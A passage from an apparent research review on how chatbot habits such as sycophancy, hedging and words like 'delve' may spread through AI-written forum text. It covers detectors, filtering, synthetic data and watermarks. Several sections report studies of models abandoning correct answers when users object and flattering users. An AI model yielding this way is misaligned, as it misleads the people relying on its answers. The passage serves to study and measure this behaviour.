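Part of the dispute over base models comes from treating two behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested them separately on 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. One test put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and the other had the user object after the model had answered.

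They also separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The *gap* is the model's preference for its own answer over the suggested one, as a difference in log-probability. The *push* is how much the claim reduces that gap:

push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a claim has a push of 1.5, a base model with a gap of 1 would switch, but a chatbot with a gap of 3 would not. The chatbot would look less sycophantic even though the claim influenced it just as much.

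Every base model deferred to claims made before the question, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from an unreliable source. Base models mostly did not back down when the user merely objected, but every later checkpoint did. The rebuttal test in the first table measures both behaviours together, because half of its rebuttals come before the question and half after the answer. That may be why its scores start high and then fall as training makes models firmer.

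Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy back through pretraining, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first answer, a verdict on a short moral story, and had a user disagree with it. From the rate at which the model changed its verdict after the disagreement, they subtracted the rate at which it did so after a neutral remark. In most lineages, models yielded to the user before supervised fine-tuning or preference training began. Later training changed the rate by a median of 11 percentage points, up in some lineages and down in others.

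In OLMo 3, yielding rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers began adding instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some of a base model's agreeableness may therefore come from chat-like examples that its developer added on purpose, rather than from web text.

Later training also determined which questions a model gave in on when a user disagreed. Two chatbots built on the same Llama base model judged a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When a user disagreed with the verdict, the chance that the chatbot changed it rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chatbot. Across the lineages, pretraining checkpoints predicted little of this pattern, while a model's own preference-trained checkpoint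 usually predicted most of it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Models probably defend an answer that a researcher wrote for them less firmly than one they chose, and Huang and Cai's main measure used an opinion that stated the opposite verdict rather than a bare objection. But Yao and colleagues cite another test in which small base models gave up their answers about half the time after a bare objection. So it is still disputed whether base models back down in conversation and how much preference training affected OLMo 3.

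### "Delve" and similar words

Word habits are easier to trace because researchers can count them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020. "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words. Juzek and Ward couldn't inspect ChatGPT's training data, so they checked likely sources such as Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts. The words were much less common in all of these sources than in ChatGPT's output, so simple copying from pretraining text is an unlikely explanation.

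They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots.

A larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), gave clearer results. Juzek and Ward had a Llama 3.2 base model and its chatbot version continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The chatbot used "underscore" 125 times per million words and the base model 4 times. For "nuanced" the rates were 51 and 0.6, though the base model's rate reflects only one or two occurrences. The chatbot used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

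In a second experiment, raters preferred abstracts with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs that differed as much as possible in such words, so the preference in ordinary pairs is probably smaller. They argue that training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate preference training, because the chatbot had also been through SFT. Testing OLMo 3's separate SFT and preference-trained checkpoints would show which stage adds the words.

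The base model's low rates are the more interesting result for the forum loop. Meta trained Llama 3.2 on text up to December 2023, which includes about a year of ChatGPT's output on the web, yet its base model rarely used these words. But its prompts, the opening halves of real abstracts from 2020, would have steered it toward human style. It might use the words more often when continuing a forum thread from 2023. Boggia cites a broader comparison of grammar and rhetoric that also found that chatbots differ from human writers more than base models do.

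### The test that is missing

None of these studies trained the same base model with and without AI-written forum text, or compared base models trained on text from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the closest comparison, Hugging Face trained models on crawls from different dates but measured only their multiple-choice scores.

Human text was apparently enough to make some older base models agree with users, so AI-written posts aren't necessary for the habit. Yao and colleagues cite tests by Perez and colleagues (2022) and Wei and colleagues (2023), who found such agreement in large base models trained before ChatGPT existed. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of these tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no agreement. These tests don't show whether AI-written text has strengthened the habit since then.

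Running the same tests on old and new base models would take few resources, but the results would be hard to interpret. Newer models differ from older ones in size and design, and some developers now add instruction data before they release the base model. If newer base models were more agreeable, that instruction data could be the reason.

A better experiment would start with forum threads from before ChatGPT and replace a known share of the replies, say 13%, with chatbot answers to the same questions. Researchers would train one small base model on the original threads and another on the altered ones, keeping everything else the same. They would then have both models continue new threads and compare the tone of their replies.

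To find out how much of any difference lasts, researchers would have to give both models the same SFT, preferably with examples written by people. The usual chatbot-written examples could push both models to the roughly 90% indirectness seen in the tests above, making a real difference between them almost impossible to see.

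## Finding and removing AI-written text before training

If new models pick up habits from AI-written forum posts, developers could remove those posts before training. The best detectors could probably catch most of them while removing few human posts, although free detectors make many more mistakes on real web pages than on test sets. Filtering may reduce these habits only modestly. In the loop model described earlier, a filter that catches 90% of AI-written posts lowers a chatbot's hedging by about 8%, because most of the hedging comes from the developer's own later training.

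### Deleting posts, giving them less weight or labelling them

Ordinary quality filters let AI-written text through. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran an AI-text detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two heavily filtered training sets built from Common Crawl. The estimated probability that a page was AI-written stayed flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. A developer that wants to deal with AI-written posts therefore has to look for them specifically and decide what to do with them.

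Deleting AI-written posts is the simplest option, but it can damage threads. Suppose a filter deletes a chatbot's reply about a water heater but keeps the next member's "That's dangerous, don't do it." A model trained on the thread can no longer learn what the member was objecting to. Deleting the whole thread avoids this problem but also removes every human reply in it.

The developer can keep suspicious posts but sample them less often for training, which makes use of the detector's uncertainty. Posts with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 then get almost the same treatment, whereas a cut-off at 0.5 would keep the first and delete the second.

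A developer can keep an AI-written post and label it by putting a marker, such as "AI-written", in front of it. The model can then learn facts from the post while associating its tone with the marker, and the developer can later ask for human-style text. Kovač and colleagues' mixed-site experiment is somewhat encouraging because models told which site to imitate mostly kept the sites' styles apart. But AI-written posts that the detector misses are labelled human, so the AI share among posts labelled human is the same as it would be after deletion. SFT and preference training could also blur the distinction between AI and human text.

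### What a filter gains in the loop model

A hypothetical forum corpus has 100,000 posts of equal length, 13,000 of them AI-written. A filter that removes 90% of the AI-written posts and 1% of the human ones leaves 1,300 AI-written posts and 86,130 human ones, so the AI share falls from 13% to 1.5%. If the filter removes only 50% of the AI-written posts, 6,500 remain and the share falls to 7.0%.

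In the worked loop model, people hedge once per 100 words, and AI text adds 2 × *m*/(1 − *m*) to that rate, where *m*/(1 − *m*) is the number of AI-written posts per human-written post. A filter with detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* multiplies that number by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). Catching 90% of AI-written posts therefore removes about 90% of the extra hedging in the corpus.

| Filter | AI share left | Corpus settles at | Chatbot, if later training adds 2 | Chatbot, if it multiplies by 3 |
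|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.30 | 3.30 | 4.28 |
| Catches 50% | 7.0% | 1.15 | 3.15 | 3.53 |
| Catches 90% | 1.5% | 1.03 | 3.03 | 3.09 |

(The corpus column is for later training that adds 2.)

A chatbot trained on purely human text would still hedge 3 times per 100 words, so even a perfect filter couldn't lower the rate below that. If the developer instead left the forum text unfiltered and halved the hedging that later training adds, the rate would settle at 2.15 per 100 words.

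Filtering matters much more when later training multiplies the habit. The best argument for using a mediocre filter is that it can stop runaway growth. At an AI share of 35% and a multiplier of 3, the habit grew without limit. A filter that catches half of the AI-written posts lowers the share to 21%, below the threshold of one third, and the corpus settles at about 2.2.

These figures are accurate only if the posts a filter misses are typical AI-written posts. A filter is more likely to miss the least chatbot-like ones, in which case filtering reduces chatbot tone more than the share of AI-written posts left suggests. The figures also depend on the model learning how to write in threads mainly from forum text. Otherwise, filtering forums changes almost nothing.

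When a smaller share of posts is AI-written, a larger share of the posts a filter deletes is human-written. Pangram classed about 2% of Reddit replies as something other than human-written. If all of those were AI-written, then out of every 100,000 replies the better filter would delete 1,800 AI-written ones and 980 human-written ones.

### An experiment that lets a detector choose the training text

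Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested weighting over ten generations. They used two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), and good-quality Wikipedia articles cut into 512-token pieces.

They first fine-tuned each model on the human text. The model then read the first half of every piece and wrote a new second half. These half-synthetic pieces went into a pool with human ones, with no labels to show which were human. A fresh copy of the original model trained on text from the pool and wrote the next batch, and so on.

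To guess, the researchers trained a detector on text from 27 language models. It was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text, but only 86% of the time on new subjects and text by GPT-4, which it had not seen in training. For each piece *i*, the detector gave a probability *qᵢ* that a model had written it, and the piece's chance of selection was

*wᵢ* = (1 − *qᵢ*)*ᵇ* / Σ*ⱼ* (1 − *qⱼ*)*ᵇ*

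The exponent *b* corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as machine-written. The paper's formula gives it a value of about 7.5, which makes a piece with a score of 0.1 about 84 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.5. A piece with a score of 0.9 is hardly ever picked, so the method comes close to deleting high-scoring text, but without a sharp cutoff.

They drew one and a half times as many pieces as the pool contained, allowing repeats but never taking the same piece more than ten times. The table shows how much this sampling lowered perplexity (how surprising real text is to the model) in the last generation, compared with training on the whole pool.

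| Model and how it chose words | Pool one third human | Pool half human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 7.3% lower | 4.5% lower |
| GPT-2, from all tokens | 7.4% lower | 25.7% lower |
| SmolLM2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 3.6% lower | 2.5% lower |
| SmolLM2, slightly favouring likely tokens | 3.1% lower | 1.5% lower |

Weighting helped every time. The 25.7% figure is an outlier, and it isn't clear why a pool with more human text should benefit so much more in that one case. The other gains were small because there was little damage to prevent. In a third set of runs, whose pool was also one-third human text, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 31.3 without weighting and to 29.5 with it.

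When half the pool was human-written, weighting even beat training on the human half alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. They may be right, but the comparison seems slightly unfair because the weighted model also trained for longer. Its training sample was one and a half times the size of the pool, or about three times the size of the human half.

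The effect on the models' own writing was less consistent. For SmolLM2 in the bottom row, a measure of resemblance to human writing was 13% lower with weighting in one column and 10% lower in the other. Nobody measured hedging or agreeableness. At least half the text in these pools was AI-written, well above most estimates for forums, and encyclopaedia articles are much easier to classify than short replies. The experiment is encouraging because it shows that an imperfect detector can protect a model's general quality, but it doesn't show what would happen to the model's tone.

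### Detector error rates by length and genre

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), from the University of Chicago, is the fullest independent comparison of detectors. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four chatbots write a counterpart to each. These are the error rates for two commercial detectors, with the rate of missed AI text given for the chatbot each detector handled worst.

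| Genre | Average words | Pangram: human text flagged | Pangram: AI text missed | GPTZero: human text flagged | GPTZero: AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

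A free detector built for GPT-2 text flagged 31% to 78% of the human-written passages as AI-written, depending on the genre, so it is useless as a filter.

These rates are optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested, which a data team can't do with an unlabelled crawl. The choice matters a lot for some detectors. OriginalityAI, a third commercial product, missed less than 5% of the text by Claude Opus 4 in every genre with tuned cut-offs, but 37% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. At that fixed cut-off, Pangram missed less than 3% of any chatbot's text.

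None of the six genres is a forum thread. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) comes a little closer by including Reddit posts. It tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models, and neither detector made a mistake. But with samples of 200, a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% could still make no errors.

Free detectors do much worse on crawled pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it should flag 1% of human text, and ran it on Common Crawl pages from before 2022. Nearly every flag on pages that old must be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The Pew survey described earlier found only about 1% with the same detector, perhaps because it used a different cut-off or extracted text differently. The mistakes clustered by site, which suggests page templates triggered them.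 Pangram's newest commercial version flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.

Open Pangram caught about 72% of the AI text in RAID, a benchmark built mostly with models from around 2023. If it did the same on the forum corpus and wrongly removed 4.5% of human posts, the AI share would fall from 13% to 4.2%, but the corpus would lose about 3,900 of its 87,000 human posts.

Requiring two different detectors to agree is safer. Open Pangram and Binoculars jointly flagged only 0.3% of English pages from before 2022. Their individual detection rates on RAID, and the overlap in their misses, imply that both would catch somewhat more than half of the AI text. Filtering this way would leave an AI share of about 6% and remove about 260 human posts.

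A team may choose its detector based on price. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's fee for a short passage at $0.0016. At that rate, checking all of Reddit's 25 billion posts would cost about $40 million, though a large buyer would presumably pay less and could skip posts written before ChatGPT's release.

### Short replies, polished posts and new models

A 12-word reply contains very little evidence for even a commercial detector to use. On passages under 50 words by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share GPTZero missed ranged from 13% for Amazon reviews to 33% for news. Pangram did better, missing at most 7% outside news. At worst, it missed 22% of very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but there seem to have been only nine of those. A developer could pool an account's short posts and score them together. This should work for an account that always pastes from a chatbot, but less well for one that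 does so once a month.

AI-assisted posts make it harder to decide what a filter should remove, because a person supplied the advice but a chatbot may have supplied the tone. In a test by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged 94% of texts that people had co-written with a chatbot, while Binoculars flagged 34%. The chatbot had produced at least 77% of the words in half of those texts, so a forum post that it had only lightly polished would be harder to detect.

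Filters set to catch more AI-written text also remove more human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as well and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Counting "mixed" labels also raised Pangram's rate considerably. Universities and journals face the same difficulty, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes for peer review.

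New models are a problem mainly for detectors that nobody updates. The two commercial detectors in *Synthetic Sources?* worked on text from recent models, while the detector in the weighting experiment lost nine percentage points of accuracy when both the subjects and the model were new. Developers can reduce this problem by scanning older crawls with newer detectors, such as a 2024 crawl with a 2026 detector.

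Some detectors rely on opening phrases that are easy to delete. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a popular set of texts for training and testing detectors. About 95% of its texts by an old Claude model began with a phrase such as "Here is", and a detector trained on these texts relied heavily on such phrases. Anyone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum is likely to delete that line first, so a detector that scores well on this benchmark could do badly on real threads.

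### Whose human writing gets removed

A filter with an overall false positive rate of 1% can wrongly delete a larger share of some people's posts. The earlier evidence suggests that error rates differ for people writing in a second language and for autistic writers, though the difference for autistic writers was small. The 28.5% false positive rate on pages with two languages is a much bigger concern. Templates may cause these errors rather than the writing, but a filter would still delete the pages. A forum where members switch between English and Spanish could lose more than a quarter of its threads.

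In other languages, detectors more often err by missing AI text. Open Pangram caught only 36% of it in a multilingual benchmark, while Pangram's commercial version caught 71%. A developer that used the free Open Pangram for every language could end up with fairly clean English forum data but leave most of the AI text in the rest.

If Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flags polite people's posts more often than rude people's, as seems likely, filtering with it would also make the remaining human text a little blunter. This would barely matter at a 1% false positive rate, but it might at 28%. A team that saw hedging fall after filtering could then attribute the whole drop to removing chatbot posts, when part of it came from removing posts by polite people.

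### Why developers add model-written text on purpose

The strongest objection to removing all AI text is that developers deliberately add large amounts of it. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out that the quality filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of their input, which leaves too little text for the longest training runs. To make up the shortfall, they used a model to rephrase web pages, producing about two trillion tokens.

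Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to see when model-written text helps. They compared web text with two kinds of model-written text: rephrased web pages and "textbooks" written from scratch. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss (the average prediction error per token on held-out text) five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%.

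Part of that gain may come from cleaning. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so a model that rewrote it in clear English was also removing junk. But Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit when they started from high-quality pages in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They had small models turn the pages into tables, tutorials, maths problems and lists of questions and answers, then trained new models on mixtures of these and the originals. Models trained on mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text did better than those trained on the best ordinary web dataset, and the best results came at 60% to 80%.

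The two teams disagree about the best share of synthetic text, but they measured different things. Kang and colleagues used loss on ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark scores. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that a question-and-answer format may help partly because it resembles the tests. Their synthetic text improved reading comprehension and factual knowledge but lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense.

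None of this shows that a chatbot's reply in a forum thread is good training text. A rephrased page keeps a person's content, and the developer knows where it came from. The pasted reply about the water heater may add nothing beyond what was in the chatbot's own training data, and it replaces what someone with hands-on experience would have written.

These studies can't settle the question of tone either, because loss hardly registers it. Suppose people open 1% of their replies with "Great question!" and a new model does so in 5%. The extra loss per reply is

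0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.025

That is 0.0003 per token over an 80-token reply. Kang and colleagues' predictions of the loss of their largest runs were off by 0.3% to 0.4%, or around 0.01 for a typical loss of about 3. This error is roughly 30 times as large, so a fivefold increase in flattery would be too small to detect from the loss. Kang and colleagues list among their limitations that they did no human evaluation and tested only one generation.

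When Niklaus and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word, "Problem:". A SmolLM2 model followed the instructions less reliably but wrote far more varied text, and models trained on its output scored higher. A quirk of tone could presumably become as common in a synthetic dataset as this quirk of format.

A developer whose pretraining text is 30% synthetic by design gets far more model-written text from that source than from forums, whose model-written posts make up about 0.1% of a training set or less by the earlier estimates. Removing chatbot replies from threads may still keep them from distorting what the model learns about how people argue, but the rest of the training data will still contain model-written prose.

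### Tracking the habit itself

The feedback loop depends on how much hedging and agreeableness the training text contains, whoever wrote it. A developer can measure both traits directly, and the result will include chatbot posts that AI-text detectors miss as well as posts by people who have started to write like chatbots.

Hugging Face has already counted typical ChatGPT expressions in each crawl, and Thomas and colleagues repeated the count by year with four of them. But an expression like "rich tapestry" is only a sign of chatbot writing and can't be used to measure whether replies have become more agreeable. A more useful record would track, for each forum and year, the number of hedges per 100 words and the share of replies that object when a poster proposes something wrong or unwise. Measuring objections requires a judging model, as in ELEPHANT. The team should use the same judge throughout,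 so that a difference between judges doesn't look like a change in the forum, and should hide the dates from it.

A team would need roughly 10,000 words from each of two years to detect a rise from 1.00 to 1.30 hedges per 100 words, the increase in the loop model without filtering. It would need about 900,000 words from each year to detect the rise to 1.03 that remains after good filtering. Real samples would have to be larger because hedges cluster in certain posts and subjects.

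The team has to keep a separate record for each site. If a crawl takes half its forum text from a blunt site with 0.5 hedges per 100 words and half from a cautious one with 1.5, the average is 1.0. If the blunt site then blocks crawlers, the average rises to 1.5 although nobody has changed how they write. The team should also sort posts by when people wrote them, since a new crawl still contains old threads.

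The record would also help interpret the test suggested earlier, in which models trained on old and new crawls continue the same forum threads. Thomas and colleagues have already pretrained suitable 411-million-parameter models on each year of three web datasets, but compared only the models' losses.

If objections become rarer on a forum, the developer could draw more heavily on that forum's older threads until objections are as common in the training data as they were before ChatGPT. Hedging needs more care, because deleting every post that contains "may" or "probably" would reduce hedging but also remove posts where the hedge is warranted, such as a plumber's post saying that a tank will probably fail within a year.

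## Marking text at its source: watermarks, dates and platform records

A detector estimates from the wording whether a chatbot wrote a post. If the chatbot's developer marks the text as it is generated, a program that can read the mark can identify it much more reliably. EU law has required such marks since August 2026, and they could eventually let developers remove many chatbot replies from forum data while losing very few human ones. For now, companies can usually read only their own marks, and most of the chatbot text already on forums has none. For older threads, the posting date is more useful.

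### How a watermark works

A chatbot often has several good choices for the next word. After "Before you replace the tank, check the", it might give "valve" a probability of 50%, "thermostat" 30% and "wiring" 20%. Normally it uses a random number to pick one. A text *watermark* replaces that random number with one that depends on a secret key. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can test for.

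*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini chatbot. For each new token, a program combines a watermarking key with the previous four tokens and uses the result to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. In the simplest version, it draws two candidate tokens from the chatbot's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie.

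Suppose "thermostat" scores 1 and the other two words score 0. "Thermostat" wins if it comes up in either draw, which has a probability of

1 − 0.7² = 51%

If the scores are the other way round, "thermostat" wins only if it comes up in both draws, which has a probability of 0.3², or 9%. The average of 51% and 9% is 30%, the word's original probability. Since the scores change with the preceding tokens, the chatbot doesn't use "thermostat" more often overall.

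The full method is a knockout tournament with many more candidates, in which the winners meet in further rounds and each round has its own scores. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. To check a text, a detector works out the same scores again and averages them over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

score = (1/*mT*) × Σ*ₜ* Σ*ᵣ* *g*(token *t*, round *r*)

Here *g* is the 0 or 1 that a token received in a round. Text from anyone without the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average more. The detector needs the key but not the language model, so running it on a large crawl takes little compute.

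A watermark of this kind shouldn't make a chatbot hedge or flatter more, because it leaves each word's probability unchanged on average. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02% between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Ratings are only an indirect check on tone, however. The method also makes a chatbot's answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike.

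### Why length matters

A single high-scoring word is no evidence of a watermark, because half of all words score 1 by chance. Take a simplified watermark with one round, and suppose the two candidates are different words 40% of the time. When they are the same word, the average score is 0.5. When they differ, at least one of them scores 1 three times out of four. Watermarked text then averages

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6

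Unmarked text averages 0.5, but a single text's average typically differs from that by about 0.5/√*T*. The table shows roughly how many watermarked texts a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones.

| Tokens | Typical chance variation | Score needed to flag | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.56 | 96% |

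The real method needs less text than this, because 30 rounds provide more evidence per token than one.

Predictable text is harder to mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the candidates differed only 10% of the time, the average score would be 0.525, and the detector would need about 16 times as much text to be equally sure. A chatbot has many ways to reassure someone about a leaking tank but only a few ways to name the drain valve. A watermark is therefore probably easier to find in a padded reply than in a terse one, which would help a developer who wants to remove the padding.

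The main advantage of watermarks over ordinary detectors is in false positives. An unmarked text's score depends on chance and the key, so a polite person or someone writing in a second language is no more likely to get a high score than anyone else. A data team can also choose the false positive rate in advance. In the simplified example, catching half of the watermarked posts takes roughly 135 tokens per post at a rate of 1%, and roughly 560 at a rate of one in a million. A team scanning billions of posts might well accept needing more text in exchange for fewer false positives.

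### The EU's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The law exempts tools that only make minor edits, and breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

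The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires companies that sign it to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission points out that the legal duty applies either way, and companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

Many forum replies are shorter than 150 words. But the exemption matters less than it might, because Pangram found that AI wrote a much larger share of Reddit posts over 250 words than of shorter ones.

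### Which chatbots carry a mark

Google was watermarking Gemini's text by 2024. Anthropic began in August 2026 with a version of the same method. It marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the marks to Europe. Anthropic is also adding the marks to older models. By November 2026, the list in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* included Claude Fable 5, from June, and Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet's mark may be unreliable when a user changes certain settings.

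OpenAI's position is less clear. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported that a ChatGPT watermark and matching detector had been ready for about a year, but that OpenAI was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. OpenAI has since signed the provider section of the EU code, but in August 2026 Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio. The December deadline applies to ChatGPT's text too. The effect on forums depends on ChatGPT's share of pasted replies, which is probably large.

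Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the leading open-weight models, were not on the European Commission's list of signatories on 18 November 2026.

Open-weight models are a problem whichever developers commit to watermarking. SynthID-Text adds its watermark while the program is choosing words and doesn't change the model itself, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) examined a possible solution, training models to produce watermarked text by themselves. Models could learn this, but they lost the ability when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary text, as people often do with open-weight models. Watermarks that barely change a model's word probabilities, which developers prefer, also took much more training data to learn.

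### Who can read the marks

A data team can use a watermark to filter out AI-written text only if it can detect that watermark. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it would publish SynthID-Text for other developers to use, but detecting Gemini's watermarks still requires Google's key. Anthropic can't use its own key to recognise other companies' text.

The EU code requires signatories to offer a free detector, but for plain text they may limit access to verified experts because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. The code lists regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups among those who should have access. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for similar groups and for businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Neither list mentions AI companies cleaning their training data, although a university or non-profit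 that builds open training sets might qualify.

Each company can at least remove its own chatbot's text. Suppose 13,000 of a forum's 100,000 posts are AI-written, one company's chatbot wrote a quarter of those, and the company's detector catches half of its chatbot's posts. Removing the 1,625 posts it catches lowers the AI share only from 13% to 11.6%. This would reduce the company's exposure to its own chatbot's quirks, but not to habits that most chatbots share.

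Shared access would help much more. If marks covered 80% of the AI-written posts and a team could catch 60% of the marked ones, the AI share would fall to 7.2%. This would remove hardly any human posts and be about as effective as the earlier filter that caught half of all AI-written posts.

By 2 February 2027, signatories to the code must make their detectors work together, for instance through a standard way of sending queries, a public signal in the text that shows which detector to use, or a shared detector. But the code doesn't require them to give training-data teams access. It also encourages limits on how many queries a user can send, to make the watermarks harder to attack, and these could make it impractical to check billions of posts. Forums may be better placed to use the watermarks, since the code encourages signatories to make their detectors available within online platforms.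 A forum could then check each new post once and include the result in its data feed.

### Missing marks and marks on human writing

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a post. Light editing probably leaves enough of the pattern to detect, but a thorough rewrite removes it. Two chatbot sentences in a long human post may also be too little text to detect. Most of the chatbot text now on forums predates the rules, and the law firm Cobalt notes that nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before August 2026. Nearly four years of chatbot replies, apart from Gemini's, are therefore mostly unmarked.

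Human posts can also carry a watermark. If Claude only corrects someone's spelling, the mark will usually be too faint to detect, because nearly all the words are still the person's. But if someone writes advice about water heaters in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word, so the post carries a full watermark even though the knowledge is the person's own. Whether a filter should remove that post depends on whether the developer is worried about where the advice came from or about its tone, which may be Claude's.

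Quotations make watermark filtering harder on forums. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that quoted text can carry the watermark into another document. A member of the home-repair forum might quote three paragraphs of a Claude reply and add, "This is wrong, and here's why." A filter that checked whole posts could delete the objection along with the quotation. Most forum software marks quotations in the page's code, so a team could check the quoted and new text separately.

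### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

Watermarks could also show whether a finished model was trained on chatbot text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that training on watermarked text leaves a faint trace of the watermark in the new model.

Their main experiment used a simpler watermark than Google's. It uses the key and the previous two tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes those tokens more likely. The researchers had a Llama 2 chatbot write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without the watermark. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of the watermarked and unwatermarked text.

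The researchers looked for the pattern by giving the fine-tuned model new watermarked text and checking whether its predictions for the next token fell in the selected quarter more often than expected by chance. With many predictions, even a tiny excess is enough to reveal the pattern. Over the 225,000 predictions they scored, a rate of at least 25.4%, rather than the expected 25%, would come up by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

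They found a trace at least that strong when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. When they could see only the model's written replies and not its probabilities, they needed about 10%. The test can also give false alarms, because a model can copy the pattern from watermarked text in its prompt. To prevent this, the researchers ignored any group of tokens that had already appeared in the prompt and counted each combination only once. Without these steps, the test on written replies gave overwhelming but false evidence against models that had never trained on watermarked text.

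The trace may be much weaker for the watermarks now in use. In a further experiment, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned models entirely on watermarked text and varied how many preceding tokens the watermark used. The table shows the typical probability of getting such a strong result by chance, after scoring 30,000 tokens of the models' replies:

| Preceding tokens used | First watermark | Second watermark |
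|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

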